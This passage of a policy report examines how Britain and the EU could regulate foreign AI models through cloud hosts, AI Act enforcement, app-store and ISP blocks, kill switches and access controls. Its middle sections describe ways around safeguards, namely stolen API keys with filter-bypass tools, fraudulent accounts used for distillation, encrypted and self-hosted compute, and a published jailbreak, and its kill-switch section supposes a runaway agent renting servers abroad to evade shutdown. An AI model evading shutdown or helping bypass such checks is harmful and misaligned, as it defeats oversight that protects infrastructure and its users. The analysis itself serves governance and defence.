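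The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. More European data centres would also give EU regulators more hosts they could regulate, though the new companies might be small and harder to supervise than Amazon.

### A Chinese model in a Frankfurt data centre

Suppose an American cloud company downloads Kimi and offers it from servers in Frankfurt, and the Lyon firm uses that service for the water company's assistant. Under the AI Act, Moonshot is still the provider of the model, the Lyon firm is the provider of the assistant, and the water company is the deployer. The cloud company has to protect the servers and the data on them.

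The cloud company would become the model's provider if it sold Kimi under its own brand or retrained it heavily enough. The company's status is less clear for a model whose developer had excluded Europe, because the Commission's guidelines do not clearly cover a company that only sells access to the bare model.

So the cloud company, which earns money from every request, usually has no duty to explain how Moonshot trained the model, and Moonshot may not even have a representative in the EU. The EU could improve this by requiring cloud companies to tell customers exactly which version of the model is running, pass on any documentation and give notice of changes. Cloud companies already know the version and control the changes, so they would not need Moonshot's help with either.

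Hosting the model in Frankfurt mainly helps protect data, by keeping the maintenance reports away from Moonshot. US authorities could still demand the reports from the cloud company, and Chinese authorities could do the same if Alibaba ran the data centre. The Lyon firm should also check its settings, because some cloud services send requests to other regions when the local machines are busy. Amazon, for instance, has offered one option that keeps requests within Europe and another that can send them anywhere.

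Moving the weights to Germany does not fix the model's flaws, such as the insecure code CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1's answers. A host can add filters, but it can also make a model worse. For example, hosts often store weights less precisely to save memory, which can introduce errors. In 2025 Moonshot compared other companies' hosted copies of Kimi K2 with its own service and found some made many more mistakes when calling outside software. An agent that orders parts or adjusts pumps depends on those calls, so the water company would need test results for the copy it uses.

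### How people get around the checks

#### Stolen and resold accounts

Attackers can use the account of someone who has already passed the checks. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get into its hosted OpenAI models. The group had built tools to get around the filters and sold access to others, who made abusive images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft later named alleged members in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the UK. Verifying the original customers more carefully would not have helped, because they were genuine.

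Illicit resellers can also open their own accounts in bulk. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. Some of this traffic came through resellers, which mixed it with ordinary customers' requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it had a reason to publicise the case. But the method shows why hosts, besides checking identity documents, need to look for accounts that behave alike, share payment details or suddenly use far more computing power.

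#### Encrypted work

Some newer processors can keep a customer's data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. This is valuable to a hospital or bank that does not trust its cloud company, but it also stops the company from scanning prompts or finding out which model the customer is running.

The same hardware may offer a partial solution because it can issue a signed certificate showing which software it has loaded. A customer could in principle use this certificate to prove that it was running an approved model without revealing any prompts. The certificate would not show what the customer was using the model for.

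#### Small hosts and private machines

An attacker can also use a host that does not check its customers. Small cloud companies are largely exempt from both the UK regulations and NIS2, and some hosts abroad advertise that they ignore complaints. In November 2025 Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian company they accused of hosting ransomware gangs. Sanctions can cut such a company off from banks and suppliers, but they do not shut down its servers, and its customers can move to another host.

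Attackers with enough money can run a model on their own hardware instead of renting from a cloud company. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on 13 H100s, or two standard eight-GPU servers, which cost several hundred thousand pounds. At half a byte per parameter, it fits on a couple of top-end desktop computers, although it runs slowly and may make more mistakes. A foreign intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford either setup. Customer checks are more likely to catch less organised attackers, who rent by the hour and reuse payment details.

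### Privacy and competition

Customer checks would require cloud companies to collect identity details from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and thieves could steal those details. Monitoring is even more intrusive, because prompts can contain medical notes, legal advice or a journalist's sources. A US reporting duty might also require companies to send information about European customers to the US government.

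Supporters can reply that cloud companies already collect much of this information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they normally ask for at least an email address and a payment method. A law could also let investigators get the records from the company only with a legal order, and exempt customers who rent little computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends balancing verification against customers' privacy in a similar way.

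But exempting small customers would defeat much of the purpose. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42, less than many small businesses pay for hosting each month. A high threshold can identify companies that train large models without affecting many people, but rules meant to catch hackers would have to cover almost everyone, which makes the privacy objection much stronger.

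The objection about competition is that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford compliance departments. Endicott (2026) writes in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that Microsoft's proposals look like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft also earns money when customers run open-weight models on its servers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer checks on customers over limits on the models.

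Its interest does not make the proposal wrong, and exempting every small host would send attackers to the least careful companies. The 2024 American plan offered a partial solution by letting American resellers use their supplier's checking system instead of building their own. Governments could also pay for a shared identity service.

Hosting conditions raise a harder competition problem because Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If these companies decided which models were safe enough to host, they could keep out competitors of firms they partly own. The News International reported in December 2026 that the EU had designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers", which brings them under stricter competition rules. A public body should therefore set any hosting conditions and hear appeals, and the cloud companies should only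 check that models meet those conditions.

The most useful first step for Britain and the EU would probably be to require large cloud hosts to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, and to investigate credible reports of attacks from any account. Hosts could do this without reading everyone's prompts. They would still miss a careful attacker who rented two servers under a false name, so targets such as water companies would also need to secure their passwords.

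## Restricting or withdrawing a foreign AI service

A regulator that finds a foreign AI service too dangerous can tell the provider to fix it, fine the provider, or try to stop people from using it. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. In early December it was still only questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so the best evidence of how restriction works comes from the Italian and German authorities' actions against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025.

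### From a request to a recall

*Article 93*, the AI Act's main corrective power, lets the European Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission cannot block a model itself, but it can fine a provider that refuses a request.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives | A view that the request is necessary and appropriate | Put its case; challenge the decision |
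| Request to reduce a systemic risk | A test of the model that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | Put its case; offer commitments instead |
| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider of a model with systemic risk | Decide what to offer |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A view that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Put its case; challenge the decision |
| Interim ban | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | Challenge the decision |
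| Fine | A finding that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | See the evidence, reply in writing and appeal |

Suppose the AI Office tests an American company's closed model and finds that it will help almost anyone attack a power grid. The office would probably start with talks. The company might offer to add filters within 30 days and limit the model's hacking abilities to customers it has vetted. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the case. It could reopen the case if the company broke its promise, the filters did not work, or the company had given misleading information.

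If the talks failed, the Commission could ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restricting it could mean supplying it only to security firms. Withdrawing it would mean supplying it to no new customers, and recalling it would mean disabling the copies that customers already have. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so a provider could dispute what recalling a model that is not part of a system involves.

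The Commission does not have to take the steps in order, but it would struggle to justify a recall if a filter would solve the problem. It cannot use a request to comply to enforce the safety and security duties for the most capable models. To enforce those, it has to test the model and request specific protections, restrict the model, or impose a fine.

The Act gives providers the general rights set out in an EU law on product inspections. The Commission must tell a provider about a procedure that affects it, hear its views and let it challenge the decision, according to *Article 94*, RGPD's annotated copy of the relevant provision. The inspection law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

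The European Commission's July 2026 procedural regulation allows it, in an emergency, to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is the fastest route and perhaps the least secure legally. Neither Article 93 of the AI Act nor the article on fines mentions interim bans, and the Act required the Commission only to write detailed procedures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has given itself a new power. Ignoring an interim ban is also not on the list of conduct that can lead to a fine.

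A provider's rights are strongest when it faces a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets removed, and a few outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

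Full enforcement for older models, such as DeepSeek's original R1 from January 2025, starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Calculating and collecting a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million:

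3% × €200 million = €6 million

This is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of the company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion:

3% × €30 billion = €900 million

The percentage of turnover sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, and must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is also relatively low for a company whose sales are growing quickly.

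The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but does not set a rate for them. Without such payments, a rich company might simply pay a single fine and keep selling a profitable model.

Collecting a Commission fine is straightforward if the company has assets in the EU. The fine is enforceable in every member state, and national authorities can seize bank balances or other property at the Commission's request. The Commission has five years to enforce a fine once the decision is final, though each attempt to collect it restarts that period.

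A company with no EU assets can ignore an EU fine. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines, and a Chinese court would have little reason to help. The Commission cannot fine the company's authorised representative in Europe instead, because Article 101 of the AI Act only allows fines on providers. It could try to recover the fine from money that European customers owe the company, but a developer that gives its model away may have no such customers.

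Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained that the authorities had found no way to enforce the fines or the accompanying orders. The Dutch authority had said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which might at least affect where they travel.

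A fine therefore puts the most pressure on companies that want to stay in Europe. A provider that earned €2 million a year there would lose less by leaving than by paying a €15 million fine, while OpenAI or Google would lose far more than that by leaving.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to a decision by Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it, but said it had removed the app from Italian app stores.

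On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its reasons in *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) included the storage of data in China, an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of an EU representative. By then officials could no longer find the app in Apple's or Google's store, but the website still worked and registered users could log in.

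The authority then tried to get help from internet providers. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the authority wrote to a trade association whose members did not include the largest companies, such as TIM and Fastweb. It pointed out the breach in the letter but could not order anyone to block the site. Italian law allowed such orders against pirated football and illegal betting, but not against a company that broke data protection law.

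DeepSeek cooperated more with AGCM, which demanded less. In June 2025, AGCM began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned Italians that its chatbot could give false answers. The company hired lawyers from a London firm and submitted three sets of proposals. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the company agreed to show warnings and terms in Italian, train its staff in Italian consumer law and try to reduce false answers. AGCM closed the case in January 2026 but could reopen it, and fine DeepSeek up to €10 million, if the company did not make the changes within 120 days.

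DeepSeek may have cooperated with AGCM because the changes required little work. Adding a warning in Italian is easier than keeping Italians' data out of China, which would mean running the service differently. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told the South China Morning Post that the promised technical improvements would be harder to guarantee than the new warnings.

A year after the order, DeepSeek's website carried better warnings in Italy, but the authorities had not stopped the service. AGCM's decision described the web chat as accessible from Italy. Only the app was gone from the app stores, and DeepSeek had removed it voluntarily the day before the order.

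### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the Commissioner announced in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025) that it had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

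Berlin's data protection authority, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform. The platform must review the report but decides for itself how to respond. Google had said by August that it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Apple had also refused by the end of the year, according to the authority's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

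The authority planned to use the platforms' internal complaints procedure next. If that failed, it could go to an independent dispute body, which cannot impose a binding decision. Almost eight months after Berlin first wrote to DeepSeek, the German app stores had not blocked the app.

The legal argument is also disputed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that the EU's rules on transferring data abroad do not apply to DeepSeek's app. European regulators' guidance partly supports this, because it does not count a person sending data directly to a foreign company as a transfer. Berlin's regulator argues that DeepSeek passes the data on to other companies in China that process it, which the guidance can treat as a transfer. That seems the better reading if DeepSeek does use such companies, but no court has ruled on the question yet.

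Even if the Berlin authority is right, enforcing data protection law through an app store is awkward. Apple and Google supply the app but do not handle users' conversations, so the authority cannot order them to stop processing the data and can only ask them to accept its view of what another company is doing.

TikTok's case went differently because the company has a large business in Ireland. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined it €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China and ordered it to suspend them. TikTok fought the decision in the Irish courts, but it could not plausibly deny operating in Europe. DeepSeek has no office outside China, so any EU data protection authority could act against it without waiting for a lead authority. That let Italy issue its order within two days, but the order covered only Italy.

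### British powers to block a service

Britain's data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the company ignored the order, the regulator would face the same difficulty as Italy. It fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British people's data. More than three years later, the two sides were still in court over whether British law applied.

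Ofcom has stronger tools under the Online Safety Act because it can ask a court to involve other companies. There are two kinds of order:

- A service restriction order makes companies that help the service operate stop doing so. The Act's examples include payment and advertising firms, and its wording is broad enough to reach a hosting company.
- An access restriction order makes internet providers or app stores hinder British users from reaching the service.

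To get an order, Ofcom normally has to establish that the provider is still breaking its duties, or that the harm from the breach justifies one. It can ask for a temporary order earlier if the harm is serious enough. Blocking access is meant for cases where cutting off payments and other support would not be enough.

These orders do not depend on the foreign company's cooperation. If a provider in Hangzhou ignored Ofcom, a British internet company would still have to obey the court. Ofcom may need such orders even against American companies. The forum 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in 2025 and later refused to pay a £20,000 fine.

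The permitted grounds for an order limit its use against AI services. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service, so Ofcom could act if the chatbot failed to protect children from harmful results. But Ofcom could not use the same powers against a chatbot for sending confidential engineering reports to China or for being vulnerable to hijacking through forged emails. In Italy, the communications authority considers DeepSeek a search engine under the Digital Services Act, while the competition authority, AGCM, thinks that needs clarification.

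Ministers could soon use vendor directions to make essential services stop using a product, but the directions would not affect most private users. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt an AI model among the gaps in British law.

### The proposed kill switch

Lord Clement-Jones and other peers proposed adding an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This power would fill part of that gap, and Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

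The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers broad powers to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to, for example, energy supplies or health services. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could probably use these powers to order a data centre to disconnect a machine. A specific power to do this would mainly add preparation, such as the drills and equipment in the peers' plan.

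Preparation is important because finding the right machines may be the hardest part. A data centre operator that rents out empty servers may not know which customer is running the agent. Shutting down the whole data centre would stop the agent's copy there, but it would also cut off everything else hosted there, possibly including hospital records or the tools security staff need to deal with the attack. Ordering the operator to disconnect one customer would do much less damage, but requires good records.

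An agent might also use computers in several countries. If it ran on a model hosted in Virginia and attacked a water company from servers in Britain, British officials could disconnect those servers within minutes. But they would need the American provider or government to stop the model, and until that happened the agent could rent replacement servers elsewhere.

A kill switch could also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. An attacker might fake signs of a runaway agent to get a competitor's or a hospital's system shut down. Ministers would have to act on incomplete evidence, so the law should at least require them to choose the narrowest order that would work, end it quickly and explain it to Parliament afterwards. With those limits, the power seems worth having for models running in Britain, but it would do little against most of the foreign services that British people reach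 over the internet.

### How well each measure works

Regulators can stop a service most effectively by acting against whoever runs the computer, if that company has a reason to obey.

| Measure | Provider's own app | Provider's API | Copy hosted by a cloud company | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the provider | Works if the provider obeys | Works if the provider obeys | Works for a closed model; the host can keep running an open-weight one | Can stop official downloads and updates |
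| Removal from app stores | Stops new installations; installed apps and the website still work | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Block by internet providers | Stops casual users; others can use a VPN | Stops direct requests; a server abroad can pass them on | Would also cut off the host's other customers | No effect on a copy already running |
| Payment restrictions | Little effect on a free app | Can stop paying businesses, except those that use resellers | Hits the host more than the model's developer | No effect |
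| Order to a host or data centre | Works if the servers are within reach | Works if the servers are within reach | Usually the best option | Can stop copies on rented servers, but not on private machines |

A provider can switch off its API very quickly. *Anthropic sperrt Claude 5 auf Anordnung der US-Regierung* (Mel, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had blocked its new models on government orders after the US government called them a security risk. As an American company, Anthropic could hardly ignore the order. A European regulator could expect similar speed from a company with large European sales, but not from one that denies operating in Europe.

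It is easier to stop businesses from using a foreign AI service's API than to stop individuals from using its app. A bank or water company will usually stop using a service that its regulator has banned, even if it could get around the technical block, but a student can install a VPN in minutes. Blocking is therefore better at protecting regulated organisations' data than at keeping a popular chatbot out of a country.

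An order to the developer may have no effect on an open-weight model running on a cloud company's servers. If Moonshot withdrew Kimi from Europe, a host in Frankfurt would still have the model's weights. Article 93 applies to the model's provider, and the host is usually a different company. National authorities could act against unsafe products built on the model, but only one product at a time.

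### Weights that nobody can recall

A regulator has very little time to act once a developer publishes a model's weights. Someone with a gigabit connection can download a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model, in a little over two hours. Even an urgent order from Brussels would probably come after people on several continents had made copies.

Removing the original file of a model's weights does not remove copies that other people have made. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

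People also adapt models and publish the results under new names. A list of banned files would miss these versions, and someone who did not know which model theirs came from would not know that a recall notice applied to it. The Berlin data protection authority (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) describes a similar problem with personal data. It says that removing one person's data from a model may require deleting or retraining the whole model, and that after publication this applies to every copy too.

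Nobody can force every user to replace a downloaded model, but how much this matters depends on who would be harmed. If the model has a backdoor, a user such as a water company is itself at risk, so a public recall notice would lead most careful users to replace the model. If the danger is that the model helps people hack, the users who obey the notice will be those who never intended to attack anyone. A recall could then take a useful security tool away from defenders while attackers kept using it.

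Regulators therefore have to decide before the weights are public. In principle, the Commission could use its interim ban at that point, because the ban can stop a model from reaching the market. But the Commission would need initial evidence of a breach and would have to know about the release in advance. A Chinese developer could also comply by excluding Europe and publishing the weights for everyone else, and Europeans could then get a copy from another site.

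A waiting period before publishing a model's weights would be more practical for developers willing to accept one. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service before it published the weights. If developers gave official testers full access during such a gap, a regulator could ask for changes while the company could still switch the model off. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone, but neither Britain nor the EU can make a developer in Beijing wait if it has no business in their markets.

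## Weighing regulation against the loss of access to foreign models

A foreign provider that dislikes a country's rules can keep its model out of that country. British ministers and technology companies often give this as a reason to regulate lightly. If a water company cannot get the best models, its staff lose a useful tool, and the people defending its network may find flaws later than attackers do. Companies have held models back from Europe, mostly because of data protection law. The most sudden loss of access so far, however, came from a US government order in June 2026 that required an American company to cut foreigners off.

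### How often companies have held models back

The fullest evidence is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

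That works out at about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI gives a total of 68 cases, so it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places. Of the four companies, Meta held back the largest share of its releases, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Europeans seldom had to wait for the best model. GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The UK never got the leading model late, and the EU did once, in 2024, when Anthropic opened the web app for Claude 3 Opus there 71 days after its US launch. The API was available in the EU and the US on the same day, so EU developers could build on the model before the web app opened there.

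The percentages weight every release equally, so a minor image model counts as much as a flagship. The headline figures also combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived. They therefore show reasonably well how often companies delay or withhold models, but they poorly reflect how much Europeans missed.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that this is because the companies' compliance departments are now experienced, the companies have more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators have explained more clearly how data protection law applies to language models.

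### Why the companies waited

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models.

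The UK kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, yet companies held back fewer models there. For example, ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta decided not to release image-processing versions of its Llama model in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of the EU's rules. Meta still planned to release them in the UK, where the rules were very similar.

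GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify it. Meta's plans to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts fit this account. Meta paused them in the UK and the EU in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns, then restarted in the UK that autumn but in the EU only the following May. Uncertainty about how a regulator will interpret a rule may therefore keep a model out of a market as effectively as the rule itself.

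The researchers had to infer these causes from public sources and call the attribution tentative. A company may blame European rules for a delay rather than admit that its product was not ready, and Meta was campaigning against such rules at the time. A delay can also have several causes, and GovAI counted only the main one. Still, the researchers would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 cases before regulation stopped being the main cause of more than half the delays, so the general finding is probably sound even if some individual attributions are wrong.

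A delay caused by regulation is not always a mistake. If a company waited because it had no lawful basis for training on people's photographs, the law worked as intended, though people who wanted the model had to wait for it. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, argues in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider delays to access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

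### What the figures can tell us about the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented the release of any model in the EU. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year dataset, and the data end before the Commission could impose fines.

The companies released their public models in Europe on time in early 2026, knowing that the Commission would be able to fine them for breaches within months. This is evidence against the fear that the Act will drive models away, but it is weak, because a company may behave differently once it has seen a competitor investigated or fined.

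The Act also gives companies little reason to delay releasing their models. It does not require official approval before release, and the Code of Practice sometimes lets companies submit the full safety report after launch. A law requiring a regulator's permission for each model would delay releases by design, and nothing in the EU or British record shows how companies would respond to such a law.

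Comparing the EU with the UK from August 2026 onwards would better test whether the AI Act delays model launches, because the two have similar data protection law but only the EU has the Act. If companies began launching models in the UK several weeks before the EU, the Act would be a likely reason. If both had to wait, something else would more likely be the cause, perhaps US government policy. Researchers would also have to allow for other changes in EU law. Markeviciute notes that the European Parliament was considering amendments to make data rules more workable for AI, while a review of copyright law could make it harder to offer the newest models.

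All four companies in the dataset are American, so it is weak evidence about Chinese developers. Tencent's licences for several models already exclude the EU and the UK. But anyone can still download the weights, so the licences keep law-abiding European firms from using these models without stopping European attackers.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to RUSI, the letter ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, was the company's most powerful public model and had been on sale for three days. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

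The US order to block foreign access to two Anthropic models applied by nationality, so it covered a French engineer working in Boston but not an American working in Paris. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses fairly easily, but an address does not show a user's nationality, and people of different nationalities might share a company account. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide instead of trying to sort its customers. By several accounts, the order was the first export control on particular AI models, as opposed to the chips that run them.

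The letter did not specify the government's security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak. Two days earlier, a well-known figure had published on X what he said was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts", but said this was not such a process. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting for up to a month before release.

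The controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. Those reports could well include the activity of European customers.

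The 18-day loss of access was much shorter than the EU's 71-day wait for the Claude 3 Opus app, but it could disrupt products already built on the model, while customers waiting for a new model can keep using their old one. The June order came without warning and cut off both the app and the API. Its effects were limited mainly because Fable 5 was so new that few organisations can have depended on it, and because the order did not name Anthropic's older models. The same order would have done far more damage if it had covered a model that European banks had used for a year.

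European leaders had little say. Several of them met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian that month, and President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the order there and that the summit produced nothing conclusive. The White House and Anthropic then worked on a method for judging how serious a model's flaws are.

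The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the American restrictions in its 7 July report, *Science Diplomacy*, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology and called for an "over-arching plan", Times Higher Education reported. Researchers who briefed MPs the day before the report believe Britain hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it to rely on in an emergency (University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*).

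### Models by invitation only

European organisations can also lack access to a model because its provider never offers it to the public. In a trusted-access programme, the provider gives a powerful model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted and approved. GovAI lists GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples from early 2026. It discusses them separately from delays to public releases, so Europeans could be unable to use some of the strongest models even in a year with no delays.

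In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with partner organisations, to give people time to study its risks. Providers have good reasons to do the same with a model that is unusually good at hacking. They can check who is asking for access, control where people use the model, and let security teams repair their software before criminals get a similar tool.

The difficulty is that foreign companies and governments can decide who gets access. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for Mythos. It notes that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among those already in the programme. ENISA did get in, but its access depended on Anthropic's decision, and within weeks the June order showed that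 the US government could override that decision.

The AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a model to evaluate it, but does not let a security agency such as ENISA use the model every day to look for flaws in European software. RUSI reports that developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company could also argue that a model it supplies only to American organisations is not on the EU market.

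CEPS objects that early access helps only those who "could already afford it". That is a fair criticism of who gets access, but less so of who benefits. A small water company does not need Mythos if the maker of its pump software has it, finds a flaw and sends every customer a fix. The companies that most need access are therefore the makers of widely used software, and many of the specialised makers are European.

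Governments could ask providers to publish their admission criteria and give organisations a way to appeal. RUSI argues that a common standard would also give the companies more political weight to resist pressure from their own government. American policy has moved the other way, with a June executive order that promises US officials access to certain models before any other trusted partner and keeps the threshold for covered models secret.

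### Reynolds's argument against a British law

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that independent researchers should be able to examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that he did not want a law requiring such tests.

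According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, Reynolds argued that no single country could pass an effective law because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried, including those it needs to defend itself. He thought that having rules but no companies to apply them to was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials worried more narrowly that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

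Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is true of American companies with British customers, but not of a developer that only publishes weights. The evidence also does not strongly support Reynolds's fear. The EU has passed a law that lets officials demand access to a model and test it, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the law had kept models out of the EU.

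Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its economy is only about a fifth of the size. A company willing to do a month's work to sell in 27 countries might not do it to sell in one. GovAI's findings on data protection show that American companies do hold models back when they find a rule costly or unclear.

The June order is a better argument against Reynolds. Britain lost Fable 5 even though it had no AI law for Anthropic to object to. It still had none in September, when the White House asked companies not to give AISI new models before the US government had tested them. Light regulation did not protect Britain's access either time. Reynolds could answer that good relations with Washington helped to reverse the September request, and that talks might have gone worse if Britain had just fined an American company. That is possible, but it is more a reason to choose a law's terms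 and timing carefully than a reason to have no law.

Some developers may also want rules. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that he had been speaking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world thought "intervention is needed" (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He did not say whether they would accept a British law or only an international agreement, which his government prefers. Reynolds's colleagues have meanwhile proposed the October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, if Smith is right, would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms itself. A minister who thinks compulsory testing would drive companies away should explain why this power would not have the same effect.

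How much access Britain would risk losing depends on what the law requires. A duty to report serious incidents gives a company no reason to delay a launch, and a duty to let AISI test a model while the launch goes ahead gives it very little reason to. Reynolds's argument applies most strongly to a ban on release until AISI approves the model, because the wait itself harms security. AISI estimated in July that defenders had four to seven months before an open-weight model could match the hacking abilities of the best closed ones. A four-week approval process would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

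Parliament could avoid most of this loss by letting vetted security teams use a model while AISI was still testing it. These teams increasingly need good tools. Burnham told the same hearing that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Keeping a service running when access ends

A foreign model can become unavailable whether or not the UK or EU regulates it, so organisations that depend on one need a substitute. Each of the main options has its own security drawbacks.

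| Backup | When it helps | When it fails | Security cost |
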